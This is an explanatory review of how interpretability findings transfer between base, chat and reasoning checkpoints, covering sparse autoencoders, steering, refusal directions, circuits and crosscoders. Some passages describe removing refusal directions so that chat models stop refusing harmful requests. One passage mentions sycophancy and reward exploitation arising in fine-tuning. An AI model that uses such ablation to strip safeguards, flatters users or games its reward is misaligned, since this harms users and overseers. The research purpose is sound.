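# Choosing base, instruction-tuned or reasoning checkpoints in interpretability research

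## The three kinds of checkpoint and what it means for a finding to transfer

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and predicts its next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers train these models in stages and often publish the weights from several stages. Each saved set of weights is a checkpoint. An open model family usually includes a base model, which has only learned to continue general text, and an instruction-tuned or chat model, which answers a user as an assistant. Some families add a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how these networks work from the numbers inside them, have to pick a checkpoint to study. Their readers then have to judge whether a result found in a base model also holds for the assistant built from it.

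### From base model to reasoning model

Pretraining produces the base model by adjusting the weights so that the model gives high probability to the token that comes next in web pages, papers and code. Everything after the base model is post-training. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) describes the usual first step, supervised fine-tuning, as next-token training with three changes. The data are pairs of an instruction and a good response. Special tokens, called the chat template, mark whose turn it is. Only the response tokens count toward the loss, so the model learns to write answers and not questions. Preference training often follows. It uses two responses to the same prompt and widens the gap in likelihood between the preferred response and the rejected one.

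Developers can train a reasoning model in two ways. In distillation, they fine-tune a model on reasoning text that a stronger model wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) uses distillation as a warm-up for reinforcement learning, and also tests the "Zero" approach of applying reinforcement learning directly to base models. The warm-up data came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose real reasoning is hidden from users, so the researchers prompted it to write a simulated reasoning trace. A distilled model can therefore learn from reasoning that its teacher did not use.

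Olmo 3, a fully open family from the Allen Institute for AI, has a checkpoint for each of these cases. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released it at 7 and 32 billion parameters together with its training data. The 7B versions are:

| Checkpoint | Released name | Starting point | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Olmo-3-1025-7B | random weights | up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of "midtraining" on selected data, 50 billion of long documents |
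| Think | Olmo-3-7B-Think | Base | fine-tuning on traces from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, preference training, reinforcement learning |
| Instruct | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Think, after its fine-tuning stage | fine-tuning on direct answers, preference training, reinforcement learning |
| RL-Zero | Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math (also Code, IF, General, Mix) | Base | reinforcement learning only |

The third row departs from the expected order. The Olmo team built the chat model from a half-finished reasoning model because it scored better, averaging 47.8 rather than 44.5 across a set of benchmarks. The resulting model gives short answers that show no sign of the reasoning training. Comparing Olmo 3 Base with Olmo 3 Instruct therefore also measures the effects of distillation from two reasoning models.

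The label "base" needs similar caution, because Olmo 3 Base was deliberately trained on instruction data and thinking traces during midtraining. A researcher who wants a model from before midtraining can use one of the released intermediate checkpoints. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) does this, using seven checkpoints per model size, from the untrained network to the end of the first pretraining stage.

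The same weights can serve as both an instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model. Qwen3 32B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, runs with its thinking mode on or off, and Ettinger and colleagues used it both ways to generate preference data. A paper that uses such a model has to report the mode as well as the checkpoint.

### The basic tools

These models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, which holds one vector per token. In Qwen3-1.7B that vector has 2,048 entries. Most of the tools below read or change this vector, *h*.

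A linear probe is a classifier of the form *w·h + b*, fitted on labelled examples to predict a property of the input, such as whether a request is harmful. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activation *h* and easy to read out, but not that the model uses it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a learned dictionary, trained without labels, that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands. In the notation of *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), an encoder computes f(x) = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc) and a decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = W_dec·f(x) + b_dec. The basic training loss, ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀, is the squared error plus a penalty for every non-zero entry of f(x). Each entry, with its direction, is called a latent, and researchers label latents by looking at the texts on which they are active.

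A steering vector is a direction *d* that a researcher adds to the residual stream while the model runs: *h′ = h + αd*, where α sets the strength. The direction can come from a dictionary. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen team's dictionary release, describes a model that mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The team found a strongly active latent for Chinese text and suppressed it, and the stray Chinese disappeared. Steering results need a control, since a large enough push in any direction will disturb the output. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* controls for this by applying a random direction, instead of a meaningful one, to half of its test passages.

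A circuit, the most ambitious kind of finding, is a small set of components, such as attention heads, that together produce a behaviour. Researchers usually find one by activation patching. Chan and colleagues give the example of a syllogism, "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", and a corrupted copy in which the second premise begins "All Q". The researcher runs the model on both, copies one component's output from the clean run into the corrupted run, and measures how much the prediction shifts. Components that cause large shifts are candidates for the circuit.

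### Four claims that a finding "transfers"

Papers use the word "transfer" for at least four different claims, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| Shared information: the same property can be read from both models | Fit a new probe on each checkpoint and score both on held-out text |
| Tool transfer: a tool fitted on one model works on the other | Fit a probe or dictionary on one checkpoint, freeze it, and run it on the other |
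| Same effect: an intervention does the same thing in both | Add the same vector at the same layer of each and compare the outputs |
| Same circuit: the same components produce the behaviour in both | Patch components in each model and compare the ones that matter |

The same information can have different effects in two models, as an invented example shows. Suppose a base model and the chat model made from it both keep a number *a* in the residual stream, equal to 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. The base model has this number because it helps predict text, since text about crime continues differently from text about cooking. Suppose also that the log-odds of refusal are always −3 in the base model but −3 + 6*a* in the chat model, so *a* affects refusal only in the chat model.

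A probe that checks whether *a* exceeds 0.5 is right every time in both models, and the probe fitted on the base model works unchanged on the chat model. But adding 1 to *a* on a harmless request raises the chat model's chance of refusing from about 5% to about 95%, while the base model's stays at 5%. Post-training did not change the representation but connected it to a new output, and no probe could have revealed that connection. Researchers have reported a real case in which a direction makes a distilled reasoning model backtrack but has no such effect in its base model.

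The claims also can't be ranked neatly from weakest to strongest. If post-training had moved the representation of harmfulness to a different direction, a probe trained on the base model would fail on the chat model and a newly trained one would succeed, even if the rest of the computation were the same. The same intervention could also make two models start refusing through different circuits, for example an attention head in layer 12 in one and a component in layer 20 in the other.

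A vector can also appear not to transfer because it was added too weakly. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and found that activations were larger in the chat version. A vector of fixed length is therefore smaller relative to the chat model's activations than to the base model's. A test of whether it has the same effect in both models should cover a range of strengths.

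### What speaks for each checkpoint

The main reasons to study base models are their simplicity and the earlier work to build on. Their training objective can be described in one sentence, they need no chat template, and they have no assistant persona to account for. Chan and colleagues list five studies that traced circuits or pathways for reasoning, on logic, mathematics, causal questions and step-by-step answers, and all five used only base models.

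They count this as a problem because a base model has learned to produce plausible text, which can include wrong answers, since textbooks print wrong answers in order to explain them. So a wrong answer from a base model may not be a failed attempt at a right one. They illustrate this with an imaginary model that has two simple circuits. One outputs whichever name has not yet been repeated, and the other copies the words that followed that name before. Given "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," this model continues "Sam made dinner", which is valid. Given the same first sentence and then "Sam made dinner. Therefore,", it uses the same two circuits to continue "Ann had lunch", which is a fallacy. They also ran 7,600 prompts of each form through 13 real base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and most of the models followed this pattern on most prompts of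 both forms.

Chan and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot assume that reasoning errors or mechanisms found in base models carry over to instruction-tuned ones, and they advise researchers to prefer instruction-tuned models for claims about reasoning. The warning seems right, but their experiment is weak evidence that the mechanisms do differ, because it included no instruction-tuned model, and one might complete the same prompts the same way. The two kinds of model are also less distinct than the argument suggests, as Olmo 3's midtraining data show. Chan and colleagues accept that the data overlap, but reply that post-training deliberately screens out bad reasoning and pretraining never does. Their objection to base models also applies much less to findings that do not depend on the model trying to be correct, such as how it copies a repeated name.

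The main argument for studying chat and reasoning models is that people use them. Much of what safety researchers want to explain also appears, or changes, in post-training. Minder and colleagues note that fine-tuning often introduces sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and they warn that long reinforcement learning could teach models to exploit the reward signal. Using a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on the base and chat models at once, they found latents specific to the chat model for false information, personal questions and several triggers of refusal. A study of the base model alone would probably have missed these. It is less clear how much of this fine-tuning creates from scratch. Minder and colleagues note that earlier researchers suspected, without conclusive evidence, that it mostly repurposes abilities the base model already has.

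In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes how his team at Google DeepMind moved from ambitious reverse-engineering toward measurable tasks that stand in for safety problems on today's models. He discusses research goals, not checkpoints, but a team with those goals will usually study a chat or reasoning model.

Chat models can be hard to study because their behaviour can depend on the template, and their history may include several teachers and training stages. Reasoning models are harder still, because an answer can depend on thousands of tokens that the model sampled earlier, while probes and dictionaries describe one token position at a time. Sometimes researchers can't choose a base model because none has been released, as Ettinger and colleagues point out for Qwen3 32B.

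### Which checkpoints have open dictionaries

Training a full set of dictionaries takes a lot of compute, so many researchers will study whatever an open release covers. Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in December, has the broadest coverage of both base and chat models. It has SAEs for three places in every layer of Gemma 3, at five model sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every dictionary comes in a base and an instruction-tuned version, so a researcher working on Gemma 3 can choose the checkpoint on scientific grounds.

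*Qwen-Scope*, from May 2026, is more limited. It has dictionaries for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, but it covers only the base version of six of them and only the instruction-tuned version of the seventh, Qwen3.5-27B. To compare base and chat versions of a Qwen model, a researcher must either train a second dictionary or assume tool transfer and run the released one on a checkpoint it was not made for. Neither suite lists a separate reasoning checkpoint, and *Qwen-Scope* has no dictionaries for the post-trained Qwen3 models, which have a switchable thinking mode.

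The two teams also trained their chat dictionaries differently. The Qwen team used pretraining data throughout, even for the instruction-tuned model, so the data may contain little chat-formatted text. McDougall and colleagues used real user prompts with responses that the Gemma models had written. They fine-tuned each base dictionary on this data instead of training a new one, relying on a 2024 result that dictionaries usually transfer between base and chat models. Training converges faster that way, and the two versions can be compared directly. But some of the resemblance between them comes from the shared starting point, so matching latents in the two dictionaries are not independent evidence that the two models represent things alike.

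## Testing a tool or circuit from one checkpoint on another

The Gemma Scope 2 team relied on a 2024 result from a test that anyone with both checkpoints can repeat. The researcher first runs the base and chat models on the same tokens and compares their activations at one layer. The researcher then splices a base-model dictionary into the chat model by replacing each activation *x* at that layer with the dictionary's reconstruction *x̂*. The remaining layers run as usual, and the researcher measures how well the model still predicts the next token. Finally, the researcher repeats the splice with a dictionary trained on the chat model. That dictionary also makes errors, so the base dictionary's score means little without this comparison.

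Three numbers describe the outcome. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Explained variance is 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖², where *x̄* is the mean activation. It is 100% for a perfect reconstruction, 0% for one that always returns the mean, and negative for anything worse. The third number, cross-entropy loss recovered, measures the effect on prediction:

recovered = (L_zero − L_spliced) / (L_zero − L_clean)

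Here L_clean is the loss of the unmodified model, L_spliced is the loss when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the layer's activations, and L_zero is the loss when zeros replace them.

### The Mistral result

In July 2024 a group of interpretability researchers ran this test on the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma v1 2B. They trained one dictionary per model on a middle layer of the residual stream, using web text from a collection called the Pile. They then scored each dictionary on both versions with 50,000 to 100,000 tokens of the same text. For layer 16 of Mistral they found:

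| Model | Dictionary | L0 | Explained variance | Loss, clean → spliced | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 101 | 69.2% | 1.70 → 1.78 | 99.01% |
| Chat | Base | 126 | 60.9% | 1.70 → 1.80 | 98.85% |
| Base | Base | 95 | 68.1% | 1.51 → 1.63 | 98.71% |
| Base | Chat | 72 | 52.6% | 1.51 → 1.79 | 96.82% |

Zeroing the layer raises the chat model's loss from 1.70 to 10.37, and the base dictionary recovers (10.37 − 1.80) / (10.37 − 1.70) = 98.85% of that increase, almost exactly as much as the chat model's own dictionary. But zeroing a layer damages the model so much that nearly any working dictionary scores high. A dictionary that raised the loss by 0.50, five times as much as the base dictionary did, would still recover 94%.

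The other columns show a clearer gap. The base dictionary leaves about a quarter more of the chat model's variance unexplained than the chat dictionary does, and it needs 126 active latents rather than 101. It is good enough for finding a latent to steer with, but less good for recovering everything an activation contains.

On Qwen, the base dictionary gave the chat model a lower loss than the chat model's own dictionary did (3.23 against 3.42), but explained less of the variance (59.2% against 76.1%). Loss measures how well the model predicts the text, and a distorted activation can happen to improve that prediction. Comparing the spliced and clean models' output distributions by KL divergence avoids this problem because any departure from the clean output counts as an error.

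### Where transfer failed, and a cheap repair

The Mistral figures above leave out tokens with unusually large activations. These make up about 0.2% of the chat model's tokens, and nearly all are newlines or the marker that begins a sequence. A dictionary trained on one model reconstructs these tokens' activations in the other very badly, and a few huge vectors can dominate the average squared error. With these tokens included, the base dictionary's explained variance on the chat model falls from 60.9% to 32.2%, while the loss rises only from 1.80 to 1.84. A paper should therefore report results with and without these tokens. They probably matter more in chat-formatted text, which has more special tokens and often more newlines.

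Transfer failed on Gemma v1 2B even without the outliers. The chat model's loss rose from 3.13 to 10.12 with the base model's dictionary, but only to 3.19 with its own. Using the chat dictionary in the base model gave a loss of 98.30, far higher than the 12.45 from zeroing the layer. The researchers noticed an unusually large difference between the weights of this base and chat pair. This is a plausible explanation for the failure, but the evidence comes from only one model.

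*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* suggests a warning sign that is easier to compute: low cosine similarity between the two models' activations on the same tokens. The similarity averaged 0.96 for a mathematics fine-tune of Mistral-7B, where the base dictionary worked reasonably well, and 0.67 for a Python fine-tune of Gemma v1 2B, where it did not. However, the Python fine-tune started from Gemma's chat version, so it may only have inherited the failure already described.

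When transfer is imperfect, a little extra training can fix most of the problem. The July 2024 group trained the Mistral base dictionary on the chat model's activations for another 5 million tokens, whereas training a new chat dictionary took 800 million. With the outliers included, explained variance rose from 32.2% to 65.4%, close to the new dictionary's 69.4%, and L0 fell from 170 to 86. They did not repeat this for Gemma.

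The group acknowledged that it had tested only middle layers, evaluated mostly on web text without a chat template, and not checked whether the fine-tuned dictionary's latents were as interpretable as a new one's. The last gap matters because none of the three numbers measures interpretability. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), dictionaries whose weights stay partly frozen at random values match fully trained ones on cross-entropy loss and give similar KL divergences. So researchers who reuse a base dictionary should look again at the texts that activate its latents in the chat model, at least for the latents their argument depends on.

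Comparing latents across two dictionaries needs a control as well. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that dictionaries trained on the same Llama 3 8B activations shared 30% of their latents when they differed only in random seed. If a base dictionary and a chat dictionary share 30%, post-training may have changed nothing. Training a second dictionary on the base model with another seed would show how much mismatch to expect from the seed alone.

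### Text, depth and the amount of fine-tuning

A dictionary trained on a base model may do badly on chat conversations because the model has changed or because the text has. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) measured the two effects separately, using dictionaries trained on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths each. Switching the base model's input from web text to chat text raised unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model, on the same chat text, added another 2–3%. Most of the 7–8% total, which is the figure usually quoted for base-to-chat transfer, therefore comes from the change in text.

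Dictionaries trained on the chat models with chat text did about 9% better than the transferred ones. They were trained on only a quarter as many tokens, so the real gap may be larger. Qwen2.5 showed almost no loss in any setting, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in its base training data.

A dictionary's training text can matter even when the checkpoint stays the same. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024) compares two dictionaries for Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. The one trained on web text could not express the model's refusal direction as a sum of a few interpretable latents. The one trained on chat data did better, and its latents also worked better for steering refusal. The Qwen team trained *Qwen-Scope*'s dictionaries for instruction-tuned models on pretraining data, so this result is a reason for caution about them.

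Galichin and colleagues also explain why transfer works. They attribute it to feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning changes when existing latents are active and creates few new ones. Transfer doesn't seem to depend only on the two models' activations being nearly the same, because they report that the base dictionaries still worked on the 13–17% of tokens where the cosine similarity was below 0.9. On those tokens the reconstruction error was only 0.3 to 0.7 times the distance between the base and chat activations, so the dictionary was capturing something specific to the chat model. Of all the latents active in either model, only 10–50% were active in both.

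The reconstruction result supports their claim. The overlap result is weaker evidence, because they selected these tokens for their differing activations, and different activations usually have different latents. A useful baseline would be the overlap between two base-model activations that are equally far apart.

How well a base dictionary works on an instruction-tuned model can also depend on the layer. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The study spliced base and instruction-tuned dictionaries into the instruction-tuned model at six layers. The two kinds behaved almost identically at the layers tested from 1 to 23, but at layer 27, the deepest tested, the base dictionary raised the loss much more. The same happened on the model's own answers to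 instructions. Galichin and colleagues found no such difference, but the deepest layers they tested were about three quarters of the way through. Their result and the middle-layer Mistral result therefore don't justify using a base dictionary at the last layer of a chat model.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a model can be fine-tuned before a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, stops working on it. This tool is a pair of models in which one describes an activation in words and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The score is again the fraction of variance explained. The four autoencoders tested were made for chat models, so the tests cover transfer from a chat model to further fine-tunes of it or its family, not from base to chat.

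Most of the fine-tunes were light and taught a model to keep a secret word, with 20 of these for each chat model. The activation shift in the table is the squared distance between the original and fine-tuned models' activations, divided by the usual variance across neutral prompts.

| Original model | Median shift, prompts about the secret | Change in score, same prompts | Change in score, neutral prompts |
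|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.300 | +0.101 | +0.091 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.263 | −0.019 | +0.045 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.516 | −0.045 | +0.048 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.720 | −0.309 | −0.075 |

The Qwen autoencoder also kept its score on four other light fine-tunes, but it became unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code. The Llama autoencoder degraded even on light fine-tunes, though it started from a higher score and ended up comparable to Qwen's. The size of the shift explains only part of this, since Gemma 3 27B shifted a lot and lost little. The last two columns show that an evaluation on neutral prompts alone would have missed most of Llama's loss, so the test text has to include whatever the fine-tuning was about.

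### Carrying a direction across with a learned map

When a direction from one checkpoint does not work unchanged on another, a researcher can try to translate it. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, ran pairs of models on the same unlabelled prompts and fitted a linear map from one residual stream to the other. They passed a direction through the map and measured recovery, which is the translated direction's effect as a percentage of the effect of the target model's own direction. Across pairs of chat models from different families and sizes, recovery for refusal steering was 54% with a map fitted on ordinary questions. It rose to 102% when they added 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the fitting data. With a map fitted only on school mathematics problems, it was 2%.

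The fitting prompts matter because ridge regression shrinks the parts of a direction along which those prompts vary little. Let *X* and *Y* hold the two models' centred activations on the prompts, one row per prompt, and let *δ* be the direction to translate. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty *λ* on large weights, gives the map W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY, and the translated direction is *δW*. If the models correspond linearly, so that Y = XA, the correct translation is *δA*. But *W* shrinks each component of *δ* to s/(s + λ) of its size before applying *A*, where *s* is how much the prompts vary along that component. If *s* is nine times *λ*, 90% of the component remains, and if *s* is zero, the component is lost entirely. Mathematics problems barely vary in harmfulness, so a map fitted on them loses most of the refusal direction.

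Armstrong and colleagues also tried four base models with their own chat versions. These figures come from a single random seed:

| Direction, base → own chat model | General map | With task prompts added |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, ARC (science questions) | 44% | 80% |
| Correct answers, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 85% | 99% |
| Sentiment | 90% | 101% |

This comparison excludes refusal because base models do not refuse reliably. Because a map can undo a rotation of the whole space, its success shows only that the two models hold the information in linearly related forms. Showing that the same direction works in both models requires transferring it unchanged. For a base model and its chat version, the first thing to try is the direction without a map.

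### Refusal directions

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) transferred truthfulness and refusal directions between base and post-trained models. The direction separating true from false statements was nearly the same in both, and the base version worked for steering the post-trained model. The refusal direction differed between the models, and the base version worked poorly in the post-trained model, although the post-trained version worked in the base model.

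Base models also refuse harmful requests. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful requests to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. The base models refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for the chat versions. Adding a refusal direction taken from either the base or the chat version raised the base models' refusal rate above 88%. In Qwen and Gemma, removing the direction almost eliminated refusals, so chat training seems to have strengthened a mechanism the base models already had.

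In LLaMA 1, by contrast, removing the refusal direction did not stop the base model from refusing. Removing the base model's direction from its chat version, Vicuna, did not stop refusals either, although removing Vicuna's own direction did. Kissane and colleagues say this could be because LLaMA 1's web data predate ChatGPT, while the other two models may have learned refusals from chatbot text in their pretraining data. But LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model, and they could not separate the two possible causes.

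Galichin and colleagues found the same one-way pattern using dictionary latents in Gemma 2 2B. Using one base-model dictionary, they picked the 64 latents that responded most to harmful requests, once from the chat model's activations and once from the base model's. The two sets shared only 5 latents. They then built an approximate refusal direction from each set and removed it from the chat model. With the chat-selected latents, the share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10%, as it did when they removed the true refusal direction. With the base-selected latents, it fell only to about 70%. A list of "refusal latents" compiled on the base model would therefore not have transferred to the chat model, even though the dictionary did.

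Some of this asymmetry may come from the prompts. Galichin and colleagues read the chat model at the end of its template and the base model at a newline. Kissane and colleagues had to alter Gemma's template because the base model produced nonsense with the original. In a follow-up check in the discussion of their post, Pythia 12B, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain user-and-assistant format and 100% when the prompt also included a short description of a helpful assistant. Researchers comparing refusal in base and chat models should therefore try several prompt formats on the base model before attributing a difference to post-training.

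### Circuits

A circuit is harder to transfer than a direction, because several components have to keep both their roles and their connections. Du and colleagues patched activations between true and false statements and mapped which layers and token positions changed a model's true-or-false judgment. For Llama 3.1 8B and its instruct version, the maps correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. This probably overstates the similarity, since they set every value in the lower half of the range to zero before computing the correlation, and single positions still differed by up to half the scale. When they patched activations from one model into the other, base activations nearly always worked in the post-trained model, but post-trained activations often failed in the base model. So the base model's representations of factual knowledge remain usable after post-training, but the post-trained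 model has also developed new ones.

In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) tested whether a whole circuit from one checkpoint still works on another. They studied anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number in the prompt on a numerical estimate, in the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked the connections between components by their estimated effect on the model's choice between the correct answer and the anchor, and kept the top 5% as the circuit. To measure the circuit's faithfulness, they ran the model on a prompt without the anchor and replaced all activations outside the circuit with those from the anchored prompt. A score of 1 means the circuit alone restores the unanchored preference, and 0 means it restores none of it.

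The base and instruct circuits shared 64–66% of their connections, close to the 66–71% shared by circuits for low and high anchors within one model, which transferred well to each other. But for low anchors in the Qwen base model, the model's own circuit scored 0.917 and the circuit from its instruct version scored 0.291. In Llama's instruct version, the score fell from 0.408 with its own circuit to 0.166 with the base model's, though its own circuit was already a poor account of the behaviour. Transfer was better for high anchors and for larger circuits, and transferred circuits still scored well above random connections. Overlap is evidently a poor substitute for testing the circuit on the other checkpoint, since the third of connections that aren't shared can include the ones that matter most. Owusu and colleagues advise checking interventions again after post-training.

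Circuits may differ even between chat models tuned from the same base, depending on the training method. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models to refuse in three ways: plain supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written reasoning about whether a request is safe, and ORPO, a form of preference training. In all three models, each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other methods, and the reasoning version's was furthest from the rest.

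The most important components also changed with the training method. In Llama 3.1 8B, an attention head in layer 30 that works against refusal had the largest effect after plain fine-tuning. After reasoning fine-tuning, the largest effect came from the feed-forward block in layer 31, and after ORPO the effect was spread over many blocks.

Some of these differences are better supported than others. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled their prompts, the ranking of components in Gemma 2 9B was stable for the reasoning version (a correlation of 0.93) but not for plain fine-tuning (0.45) or ORPO (0.39). ORPO also used a different set of prompts, about 11,000 instead of 20,000, so its results can't be attributed to the method alone. The differences between plain and reasoning fine-tuning in Llama are better supported, and they are enough reason to doubt that a refusal circuit found in one chat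 model applies to another, even when both come from the same base.

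## Measuring what chat training changed inside a model

A base model's dictionary often reconstructs the chat model's activations well, but this does not show that chat training added nothing. Explained variance is an average over all tokens, so a rare concept hardly affects it. Suppose chat training adds a direction that is active on one token in a thousand, and that its squared length there equals the average variance of the activations. A dictionary that missed this direction completely would lose about 0.1 percentage points of explained variance, even if the direction determined whether the model refuses. A base dictionary might also reconstruct the new direction from a mixture of old latents, so the reconstruction error would not reveal it.

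As described earlier, two dictionaries trained on the same model disagree when their random seeds differ, which is a problem for methods that train a separate dictionary on each model and look for unmatched latents. A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on both models at once, so it avoids the matching step. It is the best-studied tool for model diffing, the study of how two related models differ internally.

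### How a crosscoder works

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method at Anthropic. The researcher runs the base and chat models on the same text and records their activations, h_base and h_chat, at the same layer. One encoder takes both vectors and gives each latent *j* a single activation f_j, with negative values set to zero (the ReLU function):

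f = ReLU(W_base·h_base + W_chat·h_chat + b)

Each latent has two directions, one per model. Two decoders use the same activations f_j to rebuild the two vectors:

ĥ_base = Σ_j f_j·d_base,j + b_base

ĥ_chat = Σ_j f_j·d_chat,j + b_chat

Training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty, known as an L1 penalty:

‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + λ Σ_j f_j (‖d_base,j‖ + ‖d_chat,j‖)

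The penalty adds the lengths of the two directions separately, which encourages latents that belong to only one model. If a latent's chat direction has length 1 and its base direction has length 0.1, dropping the base direction cuts the summed length from 1.1 to 1. If the penalty instead treated the two directions as one long vector, dropping the base direction would cut the length only from about 1.005 to 1, so the penalty would do little to remove it.

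After training, the researcher sorts the latents by relative norm difference:

Δ_j = ½ · [1 + (‖d_chat,j‖ − ‖d_base,j‖) / max(‖d_chat,j‖, ‖d_base,j‖)]

A value of 1 means the base direction has zero length, 0 means the chat direction has zero length, and 0.5 means the two are equally long. Minder and colleagues call a latent base-only if its value is from 0 to 0.1, shared if it is from 0.4 to 0.6, and chat-only if it is from 0.9 to 1.

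### The first results, on Claude 3 Sonnet

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups. Between four and five thousand were specific to each model, and nearly all the rest were shared. Some of the base-specific latents represented conversations in which the assistant behaves in ways that Claude's training discourages. But most of the model-specific latents were hard to interpret, and the team presented the experiment as preliminary.

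Nearly all the shared latents had closely aligned directions in the two models, but a few thousand had directions that were almost unrelated or opposed. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an existing concept in a new way, but they did not test this. An analysis of only the chat-only latents will miss such cases.

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a follow-up note from Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, offers a reason why model-specific latents are hard to interpret. These latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts. A shared latent adds twice as much to the penalty but reduces the error in two models, so when the dictionary is too small for every concept, a model-specific latent has to respond to more contexts to reduce the error as much. The researchers reproduced the effect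 with synthetic data, but only when the dictionary was small relative to the number of true concepts.

To fix this, they forced about 10,000 of 250,000 latents to be shared and applied only 10–20% of the usual penalty to them, so that these latents would represent what the models have in common. With this change, most model-specific latents in a comparison of a base model and a fine-tuned assistant became interpretable, and they concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour.

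The two models always had nearly the same number of model-specific latents, often for similar contexts, although one would expect fine-tuning to add more than it removes. This suggests that some pairs of "exclusive" latents represent a single concept whose use has changed slightly.

### Latents that only look chat-only

Minder and colleagues found two ways the L1 penalty can make a shared concept look new. In the first, which they call complete shrinkage, the concept is weaker in the base model, and the penalty pushes its base direction to zero.

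In an invented example, a latent has activations 2 and 1 on two tokens. The chat model's activations there are (2, 0) and (1, 0), and the base model's are half as large, (1, 0) and (0.5, 0). Without a penalty, the best directions are (1, 0) for the chat model and (0.5, 0) for the base model. With λ = 2 and the latent's activations held fixed, the penalty shortens each direction by 0.6, or to zero if it is shorter than that. The chat direction becomes (0.4, 0) and the base direction becomes (0, 0). The relative norm difference is now 1, so the latent counts as chat-only even though the concept is also present in the base model.

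The other artefact is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder describes one shared concept with separate latents for the two models. If a chat-only and a base-only latent are always active together, their combined penalty is f·‖d_chat‖ + f·‖d_base‖, the same as for a single shared latent, so the loss does not favour the shared version. Minder and colleagues found chat-only and base-only latents that pointed in the same direction.

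To detect both problems they introduced latent scaling. It asks how much of a latent's chat direction would best explain the base model's activations:

β_base = argmin_β Σ_i ‖β·f(x_i)·d_chat − h_base(x_i)‖²

The solution is β_base = Σ_i f(x_i)·(d_chat·h_base(x_i)) / (‖d_chat‖² Σ_i f(x_i)²). The researcher computes β_chat in the same way from the chat activations and takes the ratio ν = β_base/β_chat. A ratio near 0 indicates a latent specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 indicates one equally present in both models.

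In the example, with d_chat = (1, 0), β_chat is (2·2 + 1·1)/(2² + 1²) = 1 and β_base is (2·1 + 1·0.5)/5 = 0.5. The ratio is 0.5, so the supposedly chat-only concept is present in the base model at half strength. The shortened direction (0.4, 0) gives the same ratio because its length cancels out.

The calculation can also distinguish the two artefacts. If the latent helps explain the base model's reconstruction error, the crosscoder has dropped something it should have kept, which suggests complete shrinkage. Decoupling is more likely if the latent helps explain the base reconstruction itself, because other latents then already represent the concept.

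### What the crosscoder found in Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using web and chat text. One used the L1 penalty and the other used BatchTopK, which keeps only the most active latents across a batch, here an average of 100 per token. BatchTopK does not penalize length, so it removes the pressure that causes shrinkage. It also discourages decoupling, because two latents for one concept take up two of the limited places.

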